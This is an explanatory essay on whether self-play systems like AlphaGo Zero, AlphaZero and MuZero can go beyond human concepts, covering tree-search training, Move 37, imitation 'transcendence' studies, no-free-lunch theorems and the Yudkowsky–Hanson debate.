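# Whether AI trained without human priors can outgrow human concepts, and what follows for alignment

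## Background: human priors, self-play and what a conceptual limit would be

AlphaZero is a program from the company DeepMind that plays chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. DeepMind gave it the rules of each game but no human games to study. It started with random moves, played millions of games against itself, and within hours played chess better than a champion program that drew on decades of expert knowledge. Researchers still disagree about how widely this result applies. A machine that masters a subject without learning from people may come to judge that subject by concepts people do not have. Some researchers see this as the promise of the method, since human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote when they announced AlphaZero's predecessor. Others consider it a hazard, because people can hardly correct a system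 whose reasons they cannot follow. Correcting such systems is a concern of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to some target. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In self-play, the system's opponents or tasks come from copies of itself. A concept here means a feature of situations that a person or a network uses to judge or act, such as the safety of a king in chess.

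### Human priors and their kinds

A human prior is anything a learner gets from people instead of finding it for itself. The plainest kind is example data, which are records of human games, texts or other work that the learner imitates. Hand-built features are quantities that an expert has chosen to measure. The 2016 version of the chess program Stockfish, which AlphaZero later played, added up weighted features such as material, piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. A network's architecture, or layout, also carries human knowledge, since an engineer who knows that the input is a board can choose a layout that suits grids. People also supply the rules of the task and the objective, which defines success.

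Two other kinds matter more outside games. Human ratings are scores people give a system's outputs so that training can favour the ones they prefer. Norms are standards of conduct, such as keeping promises or driving on the agreed side of the road. A learner may pick them up from examples, ratings or explicit instructions.

Researchers say that a system learned "from scratch" when its training began from random weights and used no human examples. The term does not cover the other kinds of prior. Four DeepMind programs (AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero) show how much remains, because each after the first dropped something that the one before it had used. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which was built for Go, a game in which two players place black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround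 territory.

| Human prior | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | AlphaZero (2018) | MuZero (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 29.4 million positions, and more for quick playouts | None | None | None |
| Hand-built features | Yes | None | None | None |
| Rules inside the lookahead | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Learned, except the legal moves in the current position |
| Network layout suited to a grid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
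| Objective | Win or loss | Win or loss | Win, draw or loss | The same, or the score in a video game |

AlphaGo was trained on 160,000 games that strong amateurs had played on an online Go server. Its network also received 48 grids of numbers describing each position. Several encoded things that Go players look for, such as whether a move would start a successful "ladder", a long forced capture. One grid marked the "sensible" moves, which excluded filling one's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive.

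*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used none of that advice. Its network received only the stones of the last eight positions and the colour to play, and the program was allowed to fill its own eyes. The paper acknowledges that AlphaGo Zero still had perfect knowledge of the rules, a scoring method, an input in the shape of the board, and the fact that a Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected, which yielded eight training examples for each position. The team also took the network's layout from the best image-recognition systems of the day.

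AlphaZero could not use the symmetries, because pawns move in only one direction. The preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the knowledge that remained. Some of it is minor. The designers scaled the random noise that makes the program explore to the typical number of legal moves, and they declared overlong games of chess and shogi drawn. The inputs also tracked castling rights and repeated positions, which matter under the rules of chess.

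MuZero went furthest in removing built-in rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways earlier programs had used the rules while looking ahead: to work out the position after a move, to exclude illegal moves, and to recognise the end of the game. In MuZero, a trained network took over all three. It turns the board into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and predicts how that state changes after each move. Training doesn't require the hidden state to resemble the real board, only to support good predictions of moves, values and rewards. The real game still supplied the legal moves in the current position and the final result. The designers also used some human knowledge of chess in choosing the input, giving the network the last 100 positions instead of AlphaZero's eight so that it could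 predict draws correctly.

"From scratch" is therefore a matter of degree. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero dropped human advice on how to play well, but kept human input that mostly described the game. The two are unusually easy to separate in board games, because the rules also determine who has won.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a network with a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the final version of the paper, describes the same training loop as the preprint.

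The network takes a position s and returns a list p, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a number v. The number estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). Both outputs are meaningless before training.

The search then examines the position by running simulations, 800 of them for each move during training. A simulation begins at the current position and walks down the tree of continuations that earlier simulations have explored. At every position on the way it picks the move a for which this sum is largest:

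Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have already taken move a from position s, and Σ N(s,b) is the total of these counts over all moves b available from s. Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that those simulations reached. P(s,a) is the probability that the network gave to the move. The papers call P a "prior probability", but it draws on human play only if the network was trained on human games. The constant c sets how strongly the search explores; Schrittwieser and colleagues give it a starting value of 1.25, and it barely grows over 800 simulations. The first term of the sum favours moves that have led to good positions so far. The second favours moves with a high P and few visits, and it shrinks as a move's visits accumulate.

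When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates the position and the search adds it. The search then updates each move along the path, adding one to the move's visit count and including the new value in its average, Q.

An invented example with three legal moves, A, B and C, makes this concrete. Suppose the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and estimates the value of the position at 0.1. After 100 simulations A has 60 visits and an average value of 0, B has 30 visits and an average of 0.05, and C has 10 visits and an average of 0.30. The square root of 100 is 10, so the formula gives:

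- A: 0 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 10 / 61 = 0.12
- B: 0.05 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 10 / 31 = 0.17
- C: 0.30 + 1.25 × 0.1 × 10 / 11 = 0.41

The next simulation tries C, the move to which the network gave the lowest probability. If it reaches a new position worth 0.41 to the player, C now has 11 visits and an average of (10 × 0.30 + 0.41) / 11 = 0.31. If the averages stay near these levels, the search will keep returning to C, and after 800 simulations the visit counts for A, B and C might be 72, 40 and 688.

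The visit counts become the training target, written π. Divided by 800, they give 0.09, 0.05 and 0.86. AlphaZero draws its move at random according to these probabilities, plays on in the same way for both sides, and at the end applies the rules to obtain the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + λ‖θ‖²

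The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. If the player in the example went on to win, it is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second term is the negative of the sum of each entry of π times the logarithm of the matching entry of p. Here it is 2.09, and it would fall to about 0.50 if p matched π exactly. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant λ, and it discourages the network from fitting accidents of the data. One step of training therefore pushes the probability of C up, those of A and B down, and v towards +1. A single position has only a slight effect because each step averages over 4,096 positions. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps.

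The new weights guide the next games, and the loop repeats. It works because the search usually finds better moves than the network proposes on its own. The network learns to propose immediately what the search needed 800 simulations to find, so the next search starts from better proposals. The results of finished games correct the value estimates. Random noise added to the probabilities at the root of the tree can also lead the search to try moves the network considers unpromising, and a move that wins can become more common in later games whether or not any person would have considered it.

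### Move 37

The most famous departure from human practice came before AlphaZero, when AlphaGo won a five-game match in Seoul in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on the methods behind such programs, Plaat (2020) recalls that experts had thought this level of play was at least ten years away, and that commentators found some of AlphaGo's moves beautiful and creative.

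AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game drew the most attention. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge of the board. In an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind explains that Go players learn early to play a shoulder hit on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, which is usually thought to leave the opponent too much territory underneath. Silver says players were so shocked that they suspected the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who watched with colleagues in London, remembers that their commentator, Lucas Baker, stopped short and then said he would not expect the move in a human game. For the next hour or two, the room was unsure where the game was heading. The stone later became part of a pattern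 in the centre that, according to Silver, won the game.

These are the recollections of people who built the program. Silver's remark that the move broke every rule goes too far, because the shoulder hit was already a standard technique with a name, and AlphaGo broke a convention about where to use it. Silver adds that players now find the move reasonable and count it as part of Go knowledge.

In AlphaGo's search, the probability P came from a network trained to predict the moves of strong human players, so P estimated how likely such a player was to choose a given move. DeepMind's figure for Move 37 was about one in 10,000. The search can still reach such an unlikely move because the exploration term for an untried move grows with the number of simulations. With the constant c = 5 that Silver and colleagues report for the 2015 version, the term for a move of that probability is 0.05 after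 10,000 simulations and 0.5 after a million. A long enough search will try the move, and if the positions that follow turn out well, the move's Q will rise and the search will choose it more often.

The version of AlphaGo that played Move 37 had trained first on human games and then on games against itself. Its designers also tried guiding the search with move probabilities from a stronger network, improved by self-play, but those from the human-trained network worked better, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. Move 37 is therefore good evidence that human examples need not confine a system that also searches and learns from winning, but it does not show that a system must do without human examples to find such a move.

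### Greater strength and new concepts

A program can beat every person using only concepts that people already have. The clearest example is Stockfish, whose evaluation consisted of features that chess players had chosen and could name. It played far above human level because it used those features to examine some 60 million positions a second. Searching quickly and not overlooking moves are enough to explain that kind of superiority.

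AlphaZero is harder to interpret. It searched about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, so its network must have contributed more judgement per position. Silver and colleagues suggest that the network let the search concentrate on the most promising lines, and they note that AlphaZero sometimes gave up pieces for a long-term advantage. Its better judgement might come from concepts that no chess player has, or equally from weighing familiar concepts more accurately, with more regard for the rest of the position. Telling which explanation is right requires looking inside the network or trying to teach people what it has learned, because match results are consistent with both.

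A novel habit counts as a superhuman concept only if it also improves performance. The corner sequence AlphaGo Zero played most often ten hours into its training was strange, but it began with a weak move, and the program later stopped playing it.

A machine can go beyond human concepts in three ways, which call for different responses. First, its idea may be *unfamiliar*, meaning new to people but within their power to learn. Go has well-documented examples. For centuries, players have refined joseki, standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered common joseki during training, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. Silver says in the interview that top players have since studied and adopted these variations. Move 37 was also unfamiliar in this sense. An idea stops being unfamiliar once people learn it,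 so whether the term applies depends on what people know at a given date.

A result may also be *unsurveyable*, meaning that it uses only known ideas but is too long for anyone to follow. The 2018 AlphaZero paper illustrates the program's search, from 100 simulations to a million, on one position from a game against Stockfish, after Black's 29th move. The program considers the pawn advance to c6 but eventually plays the one to d5. A club player could replay any single line in the search tree, since each consists of ordinary chess moves. But a person who spent one second on each of the million simulations would need more than eleven days, and would still have to keep all of them in mind. The published diagram shows only the ten most visited positions at each stage. There may be a short explanation of the pawn move that a good player could give. If there isn't, the grounds for the move are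 unsurveyable, even though they contain no foreign concept. Better tools, summaries and automatic checks can help with unsurveyable results in a way that lessons cannot.

The last possibility is an *ungraspable* idea, one that people could not learn however good the teaching or however long they had. There may be no known instance, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose that one of the numbers in MuZero's hidden state tracked a property of Go positions that depended on thousands of small interactions and had no shorter description. Suppose also that the number improved the program's play, and that no amount of practice allowed a person to guess it better than chance. MuZero's training would permit this, since it doesn't constrain what the hidden state means, but that isn't evidence that it has happened. The claim that such a property is ungraspable is also easier to refute than to prove,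 because one person learning it would be enough to refute the claim, while years of failed lessons might only reflect poor teaching.

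## Theory: whether human knowledge is a ceiling or a support

AlphaZero learned without human games, but that alone does not show that human games would have held it back, or that other subjects resemble chess and Go. Researchers who expect human priors to limit AI in general rely on an argument about how much a system can learn from people. Critics reply that every learner needs built-in assumptions, and that people learn quickly only because they already know so much.

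### The ceiling argument

The fullest version comes from Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Richard Sutton is co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. By "experience" the two mean data that a system produces by acting and observing what follows. Their argument has four steps:

1. Imitation reproduces human judgement, so a system that learns to predict what people write or do becomes roughly as competent as they are.
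2. Human judgement contains errors that people share, and the imitator inherits them.
3. Human ratings do not lift the limit, because raters reward only what they recognise as good.
4. Going further therefore takes experience, which lets a system test its assumptions against results.

Silver and Sutton use history to show how a system trained on human reasoning can share its errors. A system trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton think machines must do the same. Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a language a computer can check. It started from about 100,000 proofs by people and generated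 100 million more by trial and error.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes a historical case against building human knowledge into AI. Many computer-chess researchers tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Computer Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from data replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

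Sutton argues that researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years, methods that can use more of it, which for Sutton means search and learning, overtake those built on human knowledge. In his account, human knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the added complexity can make it harder to use more computation.

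These cases mostly concern knowledge that engineers wrote into programs by hand. They provide much less evidence about example data, since the winning speech and vision systems learned from large collections of recordings and pictures that people had made and often labelled. Sutton also chose the cases, and he did not count the projects in which search and learning failed for lack of knowledge. So *The Bitter Lesson* is good evidence against hand-built features, but the claim that human examples and ratings also impose a ceiling must be supported by the four steps above.

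### Beating one's teachers by averaging

The step about imitation is false as stated, because a learner that only imitates can outperform every one of its teachers. Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. A learner that copies the majority answer is wrong when all three err (0.3³ = 2.7%) or exactly two do (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 18.9%), for a total of 21.6%. With five advisers the error rate is 16.3%, and it approaches zero as the number of advisers grows.

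When the advisers all share one prejudice, voting does not remove it. If the prejudice makes them all wrong on the same tenth of the questions, the majority will be wrong on at least that tenth, however many like-minded advisers join. Voting can even increase errors on hard questions. If each of three advisers independently gets such questions wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 64.8% of the time.

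A network that imitates many people can take such a vote without anyone organising it. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this happens. The network learns a probability for each possible answer. If it draws its answers at random in those proportions, it behaves like a person picked at random from the crowd. Zhang and colleagues prove that it then cannot beat the best person it imitates, provided that each person is equally likely to have supplied the example in any given situation. This is because its expected score is the average of those people's scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

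The result depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. At a temperature near zero, the network almost always gives its most probable answer. If 40% of players find the right move in some position and the rest are split among a dozen poor ones, the network plays the right move nearly every time.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess with games from Lichess. They trained networks to continue written game records, without giving them a board or the rules. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 networks both played at about 1500. The gain was large for the network trained on the weakest players, since a player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score roughly 95% of the points.

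The gain came mostly from a few positions per game. By Stockfish's estimates, lowering the temperature raised the network's chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This would be expected if the vote mainly prevents blunders.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, whereas a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied more in the weaker players' games. Three groups of players are too few to establish the explanation, but it agrees with the arithmetic of the advisers, in which averaging removes scattered errors and leaves shared ones. The team adds that its results are not evidence that a network can find solutions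 beyond a human expert's reach.

An imitator can also do better than its sources, even without voting, if people write more about the subjects they know best. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, drops the assumption that every teacher is equally likely to speak on every subject. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 50% of questions about cryptography, and the reverse is true of a cryptographer. Each is right 70% of the time overall. If each writes four-fifths of the texts in their own field, a network that imitates the mixture will be right on 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the questions in both fields. This works even if people outside a field share a misconception, as long as those who know better write more about it.

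Abreu and colleagues confirmed both effects using invented facts about fictional people and places, which the networks could not have encountered before. A network trained on 100 simulated experts, who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, answered over 80% of questions correctly. When the experts wrote mainly about what they knew, a network trained on enough of them came close to perfect accuracy, even though each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

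A harder test used questions that required two facts, where no single expert knew both. A network scored 34%, compared with 20% for a simple guess from word statistics. Its score rose to over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. The network can therefore produce answers that none of its teachers knew, but it does so by combining facts they supplied. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

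Human records may also contain more than human judgement. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, an astronomer who recorded the planets' positions nightly in the late 1500s. Brahe never found the laws of their motion, but a system trained to predict the next entry in his journal would do better if it worked them out, because the planets determined what he wrote. The same page cites experiments in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. The example therefore shows only that, in principle, human understanding doesn't limit what a system can learn by imitation. How far a real network gets depends on its design, data and training.

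### Shared errors and human ratings

Shared errors are the more serious obstacle, as the advisers show, because more imitation of the same people cannot remove them unless the data also contain observations that contradict what those people believe. But in the history that Silver and Sutton cite, the people who overturned Newton's mechanics had learned it first, and used it to work out which measurements did not fit. They could test the concepts they inherited, so those concepts did not stop them. This example is a reason to give a system experience, but not to withhold human knowledge from it.

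Human ratings limit a system when people judge an action before seeing its consequences, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. A Go professional asked to score each of AlphaGo's moves would probably have marked down Move 37, since players watching the game thought it was a mistake. Training on such scores would have made AlphaGo less likely to play it. Silver and Sutton count people as a source of experience when they report what happened after an action, such as that a cake tasted good. They propose building rewards from such reports and from measurements of consequences.

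"Welcome to the Era of Experience" calls the limit set by human prejudgement "impenetrable", which is too strong if it means that raters cannot reward anything better than their own work. People can often recognise a good solution that they could not have found. Raters hold a system back only where they fail to see the merit of what it does, and they can learn to recognise that merit, as Go players did with Move 37.

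Silver and Sutton do not ask for systems without human priors, and their example AlphaProof began with human proofs. They also concede that programs such as AlphaZero never moved from games with exact rules and rewards to open-ended problems, and that later systems got their breadth from human data. Their argument shows that human data are not enough for some purposes. To show that human data also lower the level a system can finally reach, they would need to show that later experience cannot undo what the data taught.

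### No learner without assumptions

The best-known theoretical argument for priors comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which the mathematician David Wolpert developed in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the idea with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways the world could be. A learner tastes six kinds and must predict whether the other two are tasty.

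Four possibilities remain for those two. Whatever the learner predicts, in one of the four it will be right about both, in two it will be right about only one, and in the last it will be wrong about both, so its average error is one half. A learner that made the opposite prediction from the same six bowls would have the same average error.

The general theorem, for a finite set of cases with yes-or-no labels, reads:

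average over all f of error(A, S, f) = 1/2

Here f is a possible assignment of true labels to all the cases, S is any training set that omits some cases, and A is any learning algorithm. The error is the share of cases outside S that A predicts wrongly. The average weights every f equally. A method that does better than chance on some assignments must therefore do worse than chance on others.

The theorem's main limit is that it weights all possible worlds equally. If all 256 worlds are equally likely, each label is in effect a separate coin toss, and six tastings carry no information about the seventh bowl. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. The theorem gives no reason to believe that all methods do equally well in the actual world, where similar things often behave alike. It also leaves out cases the learner has already seen, and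 it treats a learner as a fixed procedure that takes in only data. Many standard methods also take in a model, which is a set of hypotheses the user considers plausible, and learning theory can show that they make good use of whatever model they are given.

According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, it remains true that no procedure can learn everything from data alone. Every learner has a bias, a tendency to extend what it has seen in one way and not another. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes a companion formula in which a learner's success on new cases depends on how well its bias matches the problems that actually occur.

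AlphaZero needs a bias too, since even millions of games cover only a tiny fraction of possible positions. But the bias doesn't have to include advice on how to play well. It can be as general as the assumption that a pattern of stones means much the same in different parts of the board. The theorem refutes the idea of a perfectly blank learner, but it doesn't settle which assumptions should come from people or how specific they should be.

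### What AlphaZero had built in

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero paper said that the program started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus challenged this description in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He treats the abilities of any mind or machine as the product of built-in procedures, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience, so a blank slate would have almost nothing but experience.

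DeepMind's programs had a lot built in before training. They were given the rules and the board, and they used convolution, a network layout that applies the same pattern detector everywhere on a grid. Most importantly, engineers programmed in tree search, so the network didn't have to learn it. An earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games had neither rules nor tree search, and received little more than the screen, the score and the joystick moves. Marcus suspected that this earlier system would fail at Go, and concluded that AlphaZero's success illustrates "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

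That inference rests partly on a guess, because Marcus had no results for the Atari system on Go. He also predicted that a system for both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than a system for either alone. Nearly two years later, MuZero weakened that prediction by playing both with less knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero had, though it kept the tree search.

Marcus and Sutton disagree more about what to build into future systems than about AlphaZero. Sutton accepts search, learning and convolution as general methods, but warns against building in human ideas of space, objects or other agents, because the world is too complicated for those ideas to capture. Marcus lists ten candidates for building in, including objects, places and causality. He takes these partly from research on infants, who seem to track objects long before anyone could have taught them to. He admits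 that nobody had searched systematically for built-in knowledge that helps across many kinds of task, so his case for these candidates is weaker than his criticism.

Two of his points concern how far AlphaZero's result extends. A version of AlphaZero trained on one size of board could not switch to another without new training, though a person can. Learning from nothing also requires that mistakes do little harm. A newborn ibex on a cliff could fall to its death if it had to learn to place its feet by trial and error, whereas AlphaZero could lose millions of games and use up only computing time.

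### What familiar cues are worth to people

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people depend on prior knowledge. They designed a game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, fetches a key and reaches a door. They told players only to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, not what the goal was. They then made versions that looked different but had the same layout and shortest solution, and gave each version to 120 new players.

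| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
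| All of these cues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

The most valuable knowledge was very general. Hiding which things were objects slowed players more than hiding what the objects were. With every cue gone, people wandered almost at random, many gave up, and some said they could finish only by memorising the level.

For comparison, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning program on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for it. People finished an ordinary version of a game like this in about 3,000 key presses. The program needed about four million, but it needed no more when the pictures were made meaningless, because it had never used their meaning. The only change that slowed it markedly was making things that behaved alike no longer look alike, after which it took nearly twice as long. This is probably because its convolutional layout has a built-in prior that similar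 patterns should be treated alike, which no longer fit the game.

The team also built a game in which human knowledge misleads players. A robot stands near a princess, and rewards lie hidden in the empty space around them. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

In these results, human knowledge made learning more than a thousand times faster in a game drawn to look like the familiar world, but it stopped people from exploring when the obvious goal was not the best one. The results do not show how good a person or a program would become after unlimited practice, which is what the ceiling argument is about.

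### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson

AlphaGo Zero also revived a dispute about accumulated human knowledge. Since 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson had debated whether a single AI system could improve so fast that it far surpassed the rest of the world. Hanson thought this unlikely because he expected capable AI to need a great deal of specialised knowledge and many components, which no single project could produce.

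Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his own side. The program discarded centuries of human work on Go, including standard openings and teaching, which was supposed to be the kind of content that takes a long time to replace. It became superhuman in three days with a simpler design, and ended up stronger than the versions that had used that work.

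Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple general tools that outperform humans at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most real problems still require complicated combinations of tools, and the human brain, the broadest intelligent system known, appears to be very complex. One capable program built mainly around one tool was therefore weak evidence about systems that can do nearly everything.

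Yudkowsky and Hanson were partly talking about different things. AlphaGo Zero shows that human knowledge of Go was replaceable, which supports Yudkowsky because people had accumulated so much of it. But the rules of Go let a program generate all the experience it needs at computer speed. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection, writing that Hanson's side might fall back on the claim that the wider world contains many facts that are slow to learn even for a very fast mind. Silver and Sutton accept a version of that claim when they note that a new drug still needs real-world trials, which take time however much computation is available.

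*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the whole debate, judges Hanson slightly ahead on the predictions that events had tested. It credits him with foreseeing that progress would depend heavily on computing power and that AI systems would come to share designs and learned content. It sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge into a computer by hand as millions of logical statements. Hanson had thought Cyc promising, but systems that learn from data have since overtaken it almost everywhere. Cyc's failure fits *The Bitter Lesson*. However, many of the systems that overtook Cyc were language models, which learned far more human content from text, so its failure does not show that human content is worthless.

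### When a head start becomes a limit

AlphaZero's search formula shows how the same prior can be a support early in training and a limit later. For an untried move, the exploration term is c · P · √N after N simulations, where P is the probability the network assigns to the move. A network trained on human games might assign a probability of one in 10,000 to a strong move that people almost never play. With c = 1.25 and 800 simulations, the term reaches only 0.0035, and the search will probably never try the move. With an untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over 250 legal moves, the term would be 0.14, or 40 times as large.

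This openness slows the untrained network's early progress. It divides its 800 simulations among 250 moves, about three each, and its estimates of the resulting positions are useless at first. The human-trained network uses nearly all its simulations on a handful of sensible moves and improves much sooner. Whether the human-trained network finds the rare strong move depends on the random noise in the search, the number of simulations and how far self-play weakens its original preferences. If training continues long enough, the two networks might end at the same strength, or the head start might leave a lasting gap.

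Mathematics does not show which of these outcomes will occur, so one has to train both kinds of system with the same design and amount of computation and see where each stops improving. The answer may also differ between subjects, since few are like board games, where a system can make unlimited attempts using few resources and the rules determine who has won.

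## Competitive games played with and without human data

Several experiments with competitive games come close to comparing the same design trained with and without data from human games, but most also change something else.

### Go: one network trained in two ways

The closest comparison comes from AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves of strong amateurs, and used it in the same kind of player. After three days, this human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions from professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. The human-trained player was also stronger at first, because AlphaGo Zero started with random moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

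Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy different in kind from human play, but its accuracy at predicting professionals' moves is weak support for that. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves. Some moves are obvious replies, but a network that had never seen a human game could hardly match professionals' moves half the time unless its judgement was similar to theirs in many positions. A larger version that trained for 40 days was far stronger, and it matched their moves slightly more often (51.3%).

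The self-taught network was also better at predicting who would win a professional game. Its error was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.25 for predicting even odds in every game. These errors come from a table by Silver and colleagues, who write the opposite in their text. The human-trained network may have done worse partly because they gave the prediction of results only a hundredth of its usual weight when training on human games, to stop the network from memorising them.

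This experiment compares imitation with trial and error, but the ceiling argument depends on how far the human-trained network would have got if it had gone on to learn from self-play. AlphaGo Master provides a closer test. It had AlphaGo Zero's network layout, learning method and search, but it started from human games and kept the hand-built features and quick playouts of earlier versions. In January 2017 Master won all 60 online games it played against top professionals. After 40 days and 29 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89 games to 11. A program therefore doesn't need to start from human games to reach that level. It is less clear whether starting from them did Master any harm, because the features or the playouts may have held it back instead.

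AlphaGo Zero's more famous result is weaker evidence about human data. After three days of training and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, using 4 of Google's AI chips while the older program used 48. It overtook that version after 36 hours, whereas the older program took months to train. But much of the gain came from better engineering. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new neural network layouts on the same self-play games, the new one was better by about 1,200 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. A player 1,200 points ahead would lose about one game in a thousand, so the new layout could account for the 100–0 score by itself.

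The training record also shows the order in which AlphaGo Zero found human ideas and dropped some of them. After three hours it captured stones greedily, as beginners do. By 19 hours its games involved territory, influence and the life and death of groups. At 47 hours its most frequent corner sequence was the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play, but it later found a new variation and preferred it. Silver and colleagues document five common professional joseki (standard corner sequences) from the three-day run. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver makes the broader claim that the program discovered every joseki people play, then replaced some, such as the knight's move pincer, with its own versions.

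AlphaGo Zero learned Go concepts in a different order from people. Ladders are among a beginner's first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training. One possible reason is that a ladder can run across the whole board, while the network builds its representation of a position from small neighbourhoods.

### Chess and shogi

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo, the champion shogi program, after less than two. Those times are short because Silver and colleagues generated the games on 5,000 chips. Four hours of training therefore took 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip. The full training runs for the final version took about nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, according to DeepMind's *AlphaZero: Shedding new light on chess, shogi, and Go*. Each game needed its own network, and Plaat notes that one trained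 on shogi cannot play Go well.

In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo at shogi with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 to 40. Schrittwieser and colleagues reported that MuZero later matched AlphaZero in all three games without using the rules in its lookahead search.

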